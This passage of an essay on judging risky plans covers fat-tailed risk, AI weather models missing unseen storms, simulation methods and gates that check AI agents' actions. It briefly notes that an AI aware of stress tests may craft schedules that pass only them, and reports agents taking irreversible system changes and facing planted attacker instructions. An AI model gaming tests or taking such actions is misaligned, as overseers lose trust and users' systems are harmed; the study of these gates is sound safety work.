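where $\beta$ discounts the future and $f(y)$ is the Student-t distribution. A fall in consumption to 1% corresponds to $y = -4.6$. Doubling that to $-9.2$ means a fall to 0.01%, where an extra unit is worth 100 million times as much as now, the square of 10,000. Far out in the tail, each doubling of $y$ divides the probability by a fixed factor, which is roughly 1,000 with ten observations. Repeated squaring eventually outpaces repeated division by 1,000, so the integral is infinite. Discounting can't prevent this because $\beta$ only multiplies the result.

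Taken literally, this means people would give up everything they have today to guarantee a little consumption in the future. Weitzman doesn't believe that, so he sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. He derives the floor from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization ending, by analogy with what they pay to reduce their own risk of dying. As that amount rises, the floor approaches zero and $E[M]$ grows without limit.

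With $\eta = 2$, valuing civilization at 100 times present consumption per person puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the floor at about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the higher floor as it is today, and a million times as much at the lower one. If the chance of falling to the floor were 1 in 100,000 in both cases, that outcome would contribute 0.1 to $E[M]$ with the higher floor and 10 with the lower one. There is hardly any evidence for choosing between these floors.

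### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) agrees that rare events can be extremely important but argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, even 1 in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when preventing them is ruinously expensive.

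Another condition is that the tail must be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. Nordhaus uses a simpler version, in which $c$ is consumption as a fraction of its normal level. When $c$ is small, its probability density (roughly, the chance of ending up very close to $c$) is proportional to $c^k$. The integral is then infinite only if

$\eta \ge 1 + k$

Nordhaus estimated $k$ from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst. Even the lower figure requires $\eta$ to be at least 3.4, whereas Weitzman uses 2 as a plausible value.

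This is useful evidence about national crises, but it doesn't refute the theorem. A country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which would be impossible if the whole world were in crisis. The simpler version also uses a thinner tail than Weitzman's, which applies a Student-t distribution to the logarithm of consumption.

Nordhaus also suggests cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records. Temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together in these records, but some of that link comes from warming releasing carbon dioxide. Attributing all of it to carbon dioxide warming the planet overstates the sensitivity, so Nordhaus uses the resulting estimate as an upper limit.

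For vetting plans, the most important objection is that the theorem does not compare policies. An outcome can account for most of the expected loss and still be irrelevant to the choice between two plans if neither plan can prevent it. For example, an asteroid that nobody can deflect is no reason to prefer one release schedule to another.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that capping the loss or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but the result is then a large finite number that depends on where the modeller put the cap or the cut. Even if physics limits the warming, the harm could still be as large as the value of civilization. In his 2011 article, Weitzman calls the infinity a "side show" and says the real problem is that the results aren't robust.

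Weitzman also tries a cap there. At 800 parts per million, the fat-tailed distribution gives about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. If such warming meant the end of humanity, and people valued avoiding it as they value avoiding their own deaths, each would pay about ten years' income to remove the risk. He points out many flaws in this calculation, but it shows that the answer can be enormous even when a cap keeps it finite.

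Weitzman rejects critics' suggestion to wait and see how bad the warming is before correcting course, because he thinks the climate responds too slowly. By his rule of thumb, if emissions stopped completely, about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air after a century, and 40% after a thousand years.

I think Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't prove expected losses are infinite, and Weitzman is right that the finite answer depends on an assumed bound. A plan's checker should therefore state the bound and see whether changing it reverses the verdict. The dam is an easier case than the climate because its losses are naturally limited to the town and the people in it. Weitzman agrees that most cost-benefit analyses deal with losses that are limited in this way.

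Nordhaus supplies a practical test, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. The analyst works out the best rule while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer ones. If the answer stops changing, the remaining tail doesn't matter much. At the dam, suppose the AI's schedule earns $50,000 a month more from electricity than the manual rule:

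| Rarest monthly event included | Extra flood cost of the AI's schedule | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80,000 | −$30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 | −$34,000 |

An analysis that stopped at 1 in 10,000 would have favored the wrong schedule. The answer settles after that, so the operator can decide without knowing exactly how likely even rarer events are. If the losses had kept growing with every row, the choice of schedule would have depended on where the analysis stopped.

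### Learned models and unseen storms

A learned model may also be unable to simulate a disaster worse than those in its data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but has never been observed.

Researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the world's weather in six-hour steps. They removed every moment with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above from its training data for 1979 to 2015, which was about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by keeping the strong storms and removing other moments at random. They trained five copies of the network on each set, then used them to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

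Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The Category 5 storms in the test fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), but the reduced training set contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa. Networks trained with strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. Forecasts from networks trained without them barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted it would weaken.

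For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong. They were about as accurate as the other networks on ordinary global weather, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the failure.

The networks did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. They could then forecast some of the Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently by using what they learned from another ocean. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure stayed in the data throughout but didn't help, because different physical processes drive them.

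The heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024 fits this pattern. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned from those storms, and none that they had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. The researchers did not retrain the models from scratch, so this evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment.

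### How AI models do on record weather

Later comparisons with conventional forecasts appear to conflict. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on local records for heat, cold and wind. Most of the AI models had smaller average temperature errors than HRES, a leading physics-based model, but HRES did better on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. These models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would have given little reassurance.

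Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Each of those AI models produces a single forecast and is trained to keep it close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible course of the weather. When the researchers compared sets of forecasts, known as ensembles, the AI models performed better. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2.

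The gap was smaller at weather stations, where the AI ensembles still missed about half the records and the physics-based one missed 62% to 63%. The results also depended on which reconstruction of past weather the researchers treated as the truth. Two widely used reconstructions shared about 317,000 records, 51% of the records in one and 40% of those in the other.

These findings are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A record high in London may be an ordinary summer temperature in Madrid, so a model can predict it without going beyond the range of its data. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

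Newer models have also improved on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose training data included a dedicated cyclone database, and which predicts intensity better than specialized physics-based models do. This suggests that better data can correct much of the weakness, but the comparison didn't test storms stronger than any in the data.

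A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere, which may already contain the developing storm. But to estimate a monthly flood risk, the simulator has to generate storms itself and get their frequency right. Sun and colleagues warn that AI climate simulators may be unable to do this for the rarest events, however many years they simulate. If the dam's rainfall model is a neural network trained on 40 years of local weather, the operator should add data from similar valleys that have had heavier storms.

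### How many clean runs are enough

Even with a perfect simulator, the operator needs many runs to show that a risk is small. If a schedule floods the town with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no flood in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still compatible with the clean runs at 95% confidence:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

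After 100 runs without a flood, the risk of one could still be 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 runs without a flood. The dam's specification requires 99% confidence, which raises the number to about 4,600. If a flood occurs in one of the runs, the operator needs about 4,700 runs in total at 95% confidence.

The runs also have to be independent. If the simulator created its weather by reshuffling the 40 recorded years, thousands of runs would repeat the same few severe storms, and none would contain a day wetter than the wettest on record.

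Clean runs provide no evidence about errors in the model, such as a wrong spillway capacity. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound on the flood risk in the simulator, but the risk on the real river can be far higher.

### Simulating rare events on purpose

Most ordinary random runs simulate uneventful months. A schedule with a flood risk of 0.04% produces about four floods in 10,000 runs, too few for a precise estimate. The operator can get more floods by making dangerous weather more common in the simulation, then correcting the estimate for this change (importance sampling).

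Suppose a severe storm comes in 1 month in 500, and one in five such storms floods the town. The operator puts a severe storm in every tenth simulated month, which makes these storms 50 times as common as they really are. About 200 of the 10,000 runs then end in a flood. Counting each as one-fiftieth of a flood gives a monthly flood risk of 0.04%, the same as ordinary sampling gives on average, but with a typical error of about 7% instead of 50%.

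The more precise estimate is only as accurate as the assumed storm frequency. If severe storms actually come in 1 month in 200, the flood risk is 0.1%, right at the limit, and more simulation runs wouldn't reveal this. The fatness of the tail affects the calculation through the assumed frequency.

A different method, called splitting, copies the runs that are getting closer to disaster. Suppose one run in ten raises the lake to 70 million cubic metres. The operator restarts the simulation from those runs with new random weather, and one in ten reaches 80 million. The same happens at 90 million and at 100 million, where the lake overflows. The overflow risk is then

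$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$

With 1,000 runs at each of the four stages, the typical error is about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs to do as well. But splitting by lake level can miss a disaster that develops in another way, such as a jammed gate that releases too much water while the lake is low.

Weather researchers use related methods that rely on a quick forecast to guess which simulations are heading for an extreme event. Sun and colleagues suggest that an AI model could provide this forecast while a physics-based model simulates the event. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI model with a physics-based climate model called PlaSim. Researchers could then add the simulated extremes to an AI model's training data, which would address the gap that the cyclone experiment exposed.

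### Stress tests

In a stress test, the operator picks a disaster and simulates how the plan would perform, without estimating how likely the disaster is. At the dam, the tests might include two severe storms in one week, warm rain on deep snow, or a storm while the spillway is blocked.

Researchers can draw tests from historical disasters, but they can also construct new disasters. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that lets a program calculate how small changes in the starting conditions affect the storm's path. The program adjusted those conditions until the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell to more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Similar changes worked for four other Atlantic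 hurricanes.

This search runs inside a model, so it can exploit the model's errors and produce a storm that couldn't really happen. Such a storm would cause a false alarm rather than let a bad plan pass, and rerunning it in a different model might show that it is unrealistic.

The operator can also work backwards to find the smallest storm that causes an overflow. Suppose the spillway is blocked and the gates release 5 million cubic metres a day. A four-day storm must then bring in 15 million a day to raise the lake from 60 million to 100 million, but only 10 million a day to raise it from 80 million. This calculation needs no probability distribution and, like the halt rule, no figure for the spillway.

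Stress tests cannot show that a schedule meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, because they involve no probabilities. They also cover only the dangers that someone thought to include. If the AI knows which storms are in the tests, it may produce a schedule that survives them but fails in slightly different ones, so the operator should keep some tests secret.

No schedule, including the manual rule, can survive a severe enough storm, so the operator could require the AI's schedule to survive every test storm that the manual rule survives. If the manual rule keeps the lake at 60 million, a schedule that holds it at 80 million would fail on a four-day storm of 12 million a day, whether such storms come once in 50 years or once in 5,000.

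## Stating the result without false precision

After the rollouts and stress tests, the operator must tell the town council what the simulation found. Suppose a million rollouts of the AI's schedule ended in 204 floods. The operator reports a monthly flood risk of 0.0204%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018% to 0.023%. The council sees that the whole interval is far below the 0.1% limit and approves the schedule.

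That interval covers only random variation in the simulated weather, not errors in the model. If the model leaves out snowmelt, the real risk could be 2%, nearly 100 times the reported figure, and the council has no way of knowing this. The result has false precision, meaning it is more exact than the knowledge behind it allows.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty that such an interval can miss. Parameter uncertainty concerns fixed numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the share of rain that runs into the lake. Scenario uncertainty concerns developments the modeller takes as given, such as how much water farmers will pump. Structural uncertainty concerns the form of the model, such as whether it includes snow.

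### Pindyck's case against the models' numbers

Economists have argued about false precision mostly in connection with the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. Robert Pindyck begins by noting that economists haven't agreed on a discount rate, and that a modeller can get a figure of a few dollars or several hundred by changing that rate alone. He compares William Nordhaus's estimate of $11 with one of over $200 implied by Nicholas Stern's work. Nordhaus and Stern used different models, but most of the gap came from the discount rate. A modeller who already favors strict or lax climate policy can therefore choose inputs that support it.

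Modellers usually handle doubtful inputs by giving each one a probability distribution and running the model thousands of times with random draws, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck's next premise is that this adds no knowledge if the distributions are guesses. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming. At the dam, if the modeller draws the spillway's capacity from between 5 and 9 million cubic metres a day and it is really 4 million, every run is wrong.

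The remaining premise is that a large computer program can make an opinion look like a scientific finding, because few people can check its equations. Pindyck's example is the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which predicted that the world would run out of resources and its economies would shrink. In his view, they ignored a basic point of economics, that rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and find substitutes. People trusted the models partly because running them required a computer. He doesn't equate climate-economy models with these, but he thinks their developers have oversold them.

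Pindyck would instead ask experts how likely various catastrophes are. In his illustration, they give a 20% chance of a 10% fall in output 50 years from now, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall. The expected loss is then 7.5% of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding these losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them gives a rough social cost of carbon. The calculation fits on one page, so anyone can see that the result still depends heavily on the discount rate, as Pindyck acknowledges. The present value of the expected loss is about seven times as high at 1% a year as at 5%.

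### The replies

Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete science rather than to how people build or use the models. If so, a panel of experts would have the same gaps. Defenders of the models add that the panel would also be relying on models, but hidden ones.

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, doubt that others could reproduce a figure from Pindyck's proposed expert panel. They also expect its organizers to choose members to balance opinions rather than for their scientific credibility. Part of their objection is that Pindyck seems to bar the experts from using climate-economy models. They overlook the 2015 version of his proposal, in which he says it is fine for experts to base their opinions on these models.

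Their better argument is that governments have to decide anyway. In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards put no value on cutting greenhouse gases because the estimates varied so much. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, finding that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2014, another court overturned the government's approval of a coal mine expansion in Colorado, partly because officials had left out the cost of its emissions even though a method for estimating it existed.

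Monte Carlo runs over guessed distributions can show what the guesses imply, so Pindyck goes too far when he says they teach us nothing. Suppose damage grows with the square of warming, and warming is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C. The average of the squares is 10, while the square of the average is 9, so a modeller who used only the average warming would underestimate the damage. Simulation is good at finding such effects in complicated models. Pindyck is right that it can't show whether the square was the correct formula.

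### What happened to the official American figure

The US government's estimates are a good test of this dispute. From 2010, a working group of several agencies ran three models on five scenarios, with 10,000 draws for each combination, or 150,000 runs per discount rate. These runs provide less evidence than their number suggests because they come from only three models. The group gave the models equal weight even though one consistently produced much lower estimates.

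Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces the figures through successive administrations:

| Published | Discount rate | Harm counted | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.5% | Worldwide | $50 |
| 2019 | 7% to 3% | United States only | $1 to $8 |
| 2021 | 2.5% | Worldwide | $89 |
| 2023 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide | $140 to $380 |

The figures use dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of a range from $1 to $380. That range supports Pindyck's claim that a modeller can get almost any result, but the table also shows that much of it comes from the choice of discount rate and of whose harm to count. For worldwide harm at a discount rate of 2.5%, the estimates differ by less than a factor of three. The lowest figures depend on counting later generations for very little and foreigners for nothing. Those choices are largely value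 judgments, which people can debate if they know about them.

What a model includes can matter as much as the discount rate. Cai describes a 2016 study in which adding five interacting climate tipping points raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Pindyck's claim that the choice of model hardly matters is therefore less well supported.

The working group's 2016 update gave four figures for emissions in 2020: averages of $12, $42 and $62 at three discount rates, and $123 for an unusually bad outcome at the middle rate. But the group also named a central value, which is easy to quote without the others.

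The federal government has since abandoned the figure. President Trump disbanded the working group in January 2025. In May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions, even when the law requires them to count the tonnes, because the uncertainties "are too great". This revoked a figure of $190 a tonne, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025). However, a state governor's new energy plan refers to the idea, according to *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026).

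In the memo, Clark shares Pindyck's doubts about the numbers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Pindyck thinks the chance of a catastrophe should drive climate policy and could justify strict limits on emissions. Being unsure how large a harm would be doesn't show that it would be small.

In 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar argument about the health benefits of cleaner air. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* recounts that the agency wrote that its past estimates for fine particles and ozone had given the public a "false sense of precision". A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that not monetizing an effect didn't mean ignoring it. That can be true if officials weigh the effect separately. But if they add up costs and benefits in dollars, leaving out a benefit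 has the same effect as valuing it at exactly zero, which is itself a precise figure. At the dam, an operator who left out flood damage because it was hard to estimate would approve whichever schedule generated the most electricity.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

A report can keep its number and still correct it for doubts about the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If $r$ is the reported risk, $q$ the chance that the argument is flawed and $s$ the risk in that case, the full risk is

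$(1-q)\,r + q\,s$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also split an argument into theory, model and calculation, each of which can fail. The model failed in 1954, when an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The theory was sound, and presumably the calculation was too, but the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

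For the dam, suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the theory is adequate, a 96% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99% chance that the software calculates correctly. Multiplying these gives about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of a flaw somewhere. Take a schedule with a reported flood risk of 0.1%, which just meets the limit, and suppose that the risk is 2% if the model is wrong:

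$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 2\% \approx 0.2\%$

The schedule now has twice the permitted risk. The second term alone is 0.1%, so even a schedule that never flooded the town in simulation would only just pass. Searching for a safer schedule in the same model reduces that term only if the new schedule is also less dangerous when the model is wrong. Better evidence about the model can also reduce it. If a survey of the spillway and a test of the snowmelt equations cut the chance of a flaw to 1%, the original schedule's total falls to about 0.12%, which is still too high, but a schedule with a reported risk of 0.04% would total about 0.06% and pass.

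This correction is milder than the discount for a proof about a model, which counted every model error as a failure. But it rests on two guesses, so Pindyck's complaint about arbitrary inputs applies here too. If the chance of a wrong model were 20% instead of 5%, the total would be 0.48%. The operator should treat 0.2% as a warning that doubt about the model outweighs the simulated risk, not as a better measurement.

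If a model reports a risk of 30%, a flaw in it could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. But when the reported risk is tiny, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. Some doubt always remains, but a plan could still pass because, as Ord and colleagues argue, independent arguments reduce the doubt. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. It added that black holes stable enough to survive would probably keep an electric charge, and that if dangerous ones could form, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The collider would be dangerous only if all of these arguments failed.

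### Alternatives to one number

The operator can also give the council several results without combining them. The three theories in the earlier example were usual storms (90% probable), heavier storms (8%) and snowmelt (2%). Each flood does $20 million of damage. The table shows the monthly value of three schedules after subtracting expected flood damage.

| Schedule | Usual storms | Heavier storms | Snowmelt | Highest flood risk |
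|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lake | $100,000 | $64,000 | −$296,000 | 2% |
| Medium lake | $70,000 | $62,000 | $12,000 | 0.3% |
| Low lake | $32,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 | 0.05% |

If the council averages over the theories with these probabilities, the high lake has the highest average, about $89,000. With equal weights, the high lake loses $44,000 on average and the medium lake has the highest average.

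**Several damage functions.** The operator could look for a break-even point, as with the shallow and deep floods earlier. With the original probabilities, the high lake has the best average if a flood costs less than about $58 million, and the medium lake has the best average if it costs more. The council then only has to judge whether a flood would cost more than that. This works well when the doubt is about values or damage, but it doesn't help if the council can't agree on the probabilities.

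In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers often make firm predictions based on unsupported assumptions, a practice he calls "incredible certitude". When two sides do this with different assumptions, he calls the result dueling certitudes. A recent dispute looks similar. The EPA estimates that repealing greenhouse gas standards for vehicles will save Americans money, while Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Someone who sees only these totals can't tell which assumptions explain the difference.

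Manski also objects to averaging climate models into a single forecast, since nobody has a convincing way to weight them. He would keep the range and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan under a given theory. The high lake's largest regret is $320,000, if there is snowmelt. The low lake's is $68,000 and the medium lake's is $30,000, both with the usual storms, so the medium lake is best by this rule. The low lake is best under maximin, a more pessimistic rule that compares schedules only by their worst results. Manski considers maximin extremely conservative. He and his colleagues have also used minimax regret with a range of discount rates to avoid having to settle on one.

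These rules don't need probabilities, but somebody has to decide which theories belong on the list. If the operator removes snowmelt, the high lake is best under both remaining theories and has zero regret. A far-fetched theory on the list counts as much as a well-supported one, so people can try to block a plan by proposing a theory in which it goes badly, or try to get it approved by having that theory removed.

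**Robust decision making**, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, starts from a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Analysts run the plan through many versions of the model, work out what the failures have in common, and change the plan to cope with them. The decision maker has to say what counts as failure. If failure means losing money, only the schedule that keeps the lake high fails, and only with snowmelt. The operator could then keep the lake high when there is no snow on the hills and lower it when there is. The other methods would not have suggested this, because they only choose among the listed schedules. But analysts can find only failures that occur in some version of the model. If every version has the wrong spillway capacity, they won't find failures that depend on the true capacity.

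Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, reject the search for a best policy when nobody can describe or assign odds to the worst outcomes. They prefer a "guardrail" set directly, which they compare to drink-driving limits and the rule against standing too close to the edge of a railway platform. Governments first rule out paths with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, then look for the best way to stay within that limit. More than 190 countries could agree on a temperature limit in Paris in 2015 without agreeing on a damage function or a discount rate.

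The dam's flood rule is also a guardrail. If a schedule must stay below 0.1% under every theory, only the low lake passes. If the limit were 0.3%, the medium lake would also pass and would be more profitable, so the choice of plan depends on the limit. Stern and colleagues accept that adding a temperature limit to an economic model doesn't show what the limit should be. They argue that exceeding 2°C risks disaster and that staying below it would have a moderate cost, whereas Nordhaus thought the costs would rise steeply. Choosing a guardrail therefore still involves a rough comparison of costs and benefits.

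When one schedule is best under every theory, averaging, minimax regret and maximin all pick it, but a guardrail may still reject it. Without the snowmelt theory, the high lake would win by all three methods, but its 0.2% flood risk with heavier storms would break the 0.1% limit. With the snowmelt theory included, the three methods also disagree with each other, because the high lake does very well under the likely theory and terribly under an unlikely one. If the heavier-storms theory stays at 8%, the high lake has a better average than the medium lake only while the snowmelt theory is less than about 8% probable. This threshold is more useful to the council than any of the averages, because a hydrologist may be able to say whether the snowmelt theory is more or less probable than that.

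### What a report on a simulated check should contain

Metcalf and Stock want an official estimate to be reproducible, open to expert review and regularly updated, with its uncertainty quantified. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the plan is dangerous while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. They also suggest testing the model on smaller, more common events. If the model predicts that the river covers the riverside path twice a year, the operator can check whether that happens.

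For the high-lake schedule, the report could contain the following:

| Item | Entry for the dam |
|---|---|
| The rule, set in advance | At most a 0.1% flood risk over 30 days under every theory, with 99% confidence |
| The result under each theory | 0.02%, 0.2% and 2% |
| What the error range covers | Chance differences between rollouts only |
| Value judgments | $20 million per flood; no separate value for lives or fish |
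| How people or software found the plan | The best of 1,000 candidates, after two rejected versions |
| Where the plan goes beyond the data | Nine days with the lake fuller than in almost all of the records |
| The chance of a wrong model | About 5%, with the reasons, and a 2% flood risk in that case |
| What would change the verdict | Proof that storms are no heavier and that there is no snow above the lake |
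| Who checked it | A second team repeated the runs; a red team looked for ways to flood the town |
| When it expires | After 30 days, or at the first snowfall |

Most council members will read only the first paragraph, so the uncertainty has to be stated there, not in an appendix. That paragraph could read: "This schedule fails because its flood risk may exceed the 0.1% limit. The risk is about 0.02% if storms are as they were last century, 0.2% if they have become heavier, and 2% if rain melts the snow above the lake. We cannot rule out either of the last two cases."

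## Using the prediction to approve, revise or block an action

An AI agent that works on a computer may take hundreds of actions a day, too many for people to discuss each one, so a program, or gate, has to check each prediction and decide whether the action goes ahead. Several research groups built such gates for language-model agents in 2026. A model estimates what an action will lead to, and the gate blocks the action if the estimated risk is above a threshold. Unlike ARIA's planned gatekeeper, these gates offer no proofs.

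### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a desktop computer or a web browser. In one example, an agent gets a project's Python code running by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. The code now runs, so a check of the current step finds nothing wrong. But the package manager and other services needed the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

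SafePred first needs a list of rules. A language model extracts them from safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the check then runs as follows:

1. A language model that serves as the world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps.
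2. It predicts how the screen will change. It also describes longer-term effects, such as whether the action blocks a later step or can't be undone.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the world model explains the problem, the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, and the check starts again.

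In one test, the agent was about to enter a placeholder password to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After this warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the password.

SafePred limits the number of attempts, but the published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when they run out. A working gate needs a rule for that case, like the dam's manual rule. The world model predicts long-term effects all at once instead of through a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step predictions of a changing screen too unreliable. This keeps errors from building up, but leaves no step-by-step forecast to compare with later events.

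Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current step, and with using no guard. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks, and WASP contains web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent.

| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
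|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These are large improvements in both safety and usefulness. But on OS-Harm, the average task used nearly twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) with the guard as without it, and took about three times as long.

The evidence is much thinner for delayed harm, which is the main reason to predict consequences at all. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. A general instruction to be safe also achieved 44, but the agent then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but they seem to have repeated the figure for all of OS-Harm by mistake. Their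 other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guard. They acknowledge that existing tests hardly cover delayed or cumulative harm.

### SeerGuard and DreamGuard

A system can also block an action without asking for a revision. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phones. It first rejects openly harmful instructions. Before each action, a fairly small model predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe, which takes about 1.7 seconds. If the label is unsafe, the system ends the task.

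The test had 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. The completion rates below are calculated from the weighted scores that Yu and colleagues report. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks completed from about 37% to 13%, but it also cut the share of low-risk tasks completed from about 92% to 65%. The predictions were decent. The model that made them answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83% for people.

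*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that keeps a numerical summary of everything the agent has done so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it, without generating any text. One score estimates the immediate danger, and another the danger building up over several steps. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate danger is high, and puts it on hold if the combined evidence is strong. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, whereas SafePred took more than 7 seconds in the same tests.

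Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a dataset in which risk builds up over many steps. On unseen SafetyDrift runs, DreamGuard caught 96% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 4% of the safe ones. With the same thresholds on another benchmark, AgentDojo, it caught 77% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29% of the safe ones. A threshold that works well in one setting can therefore work much less well in another.

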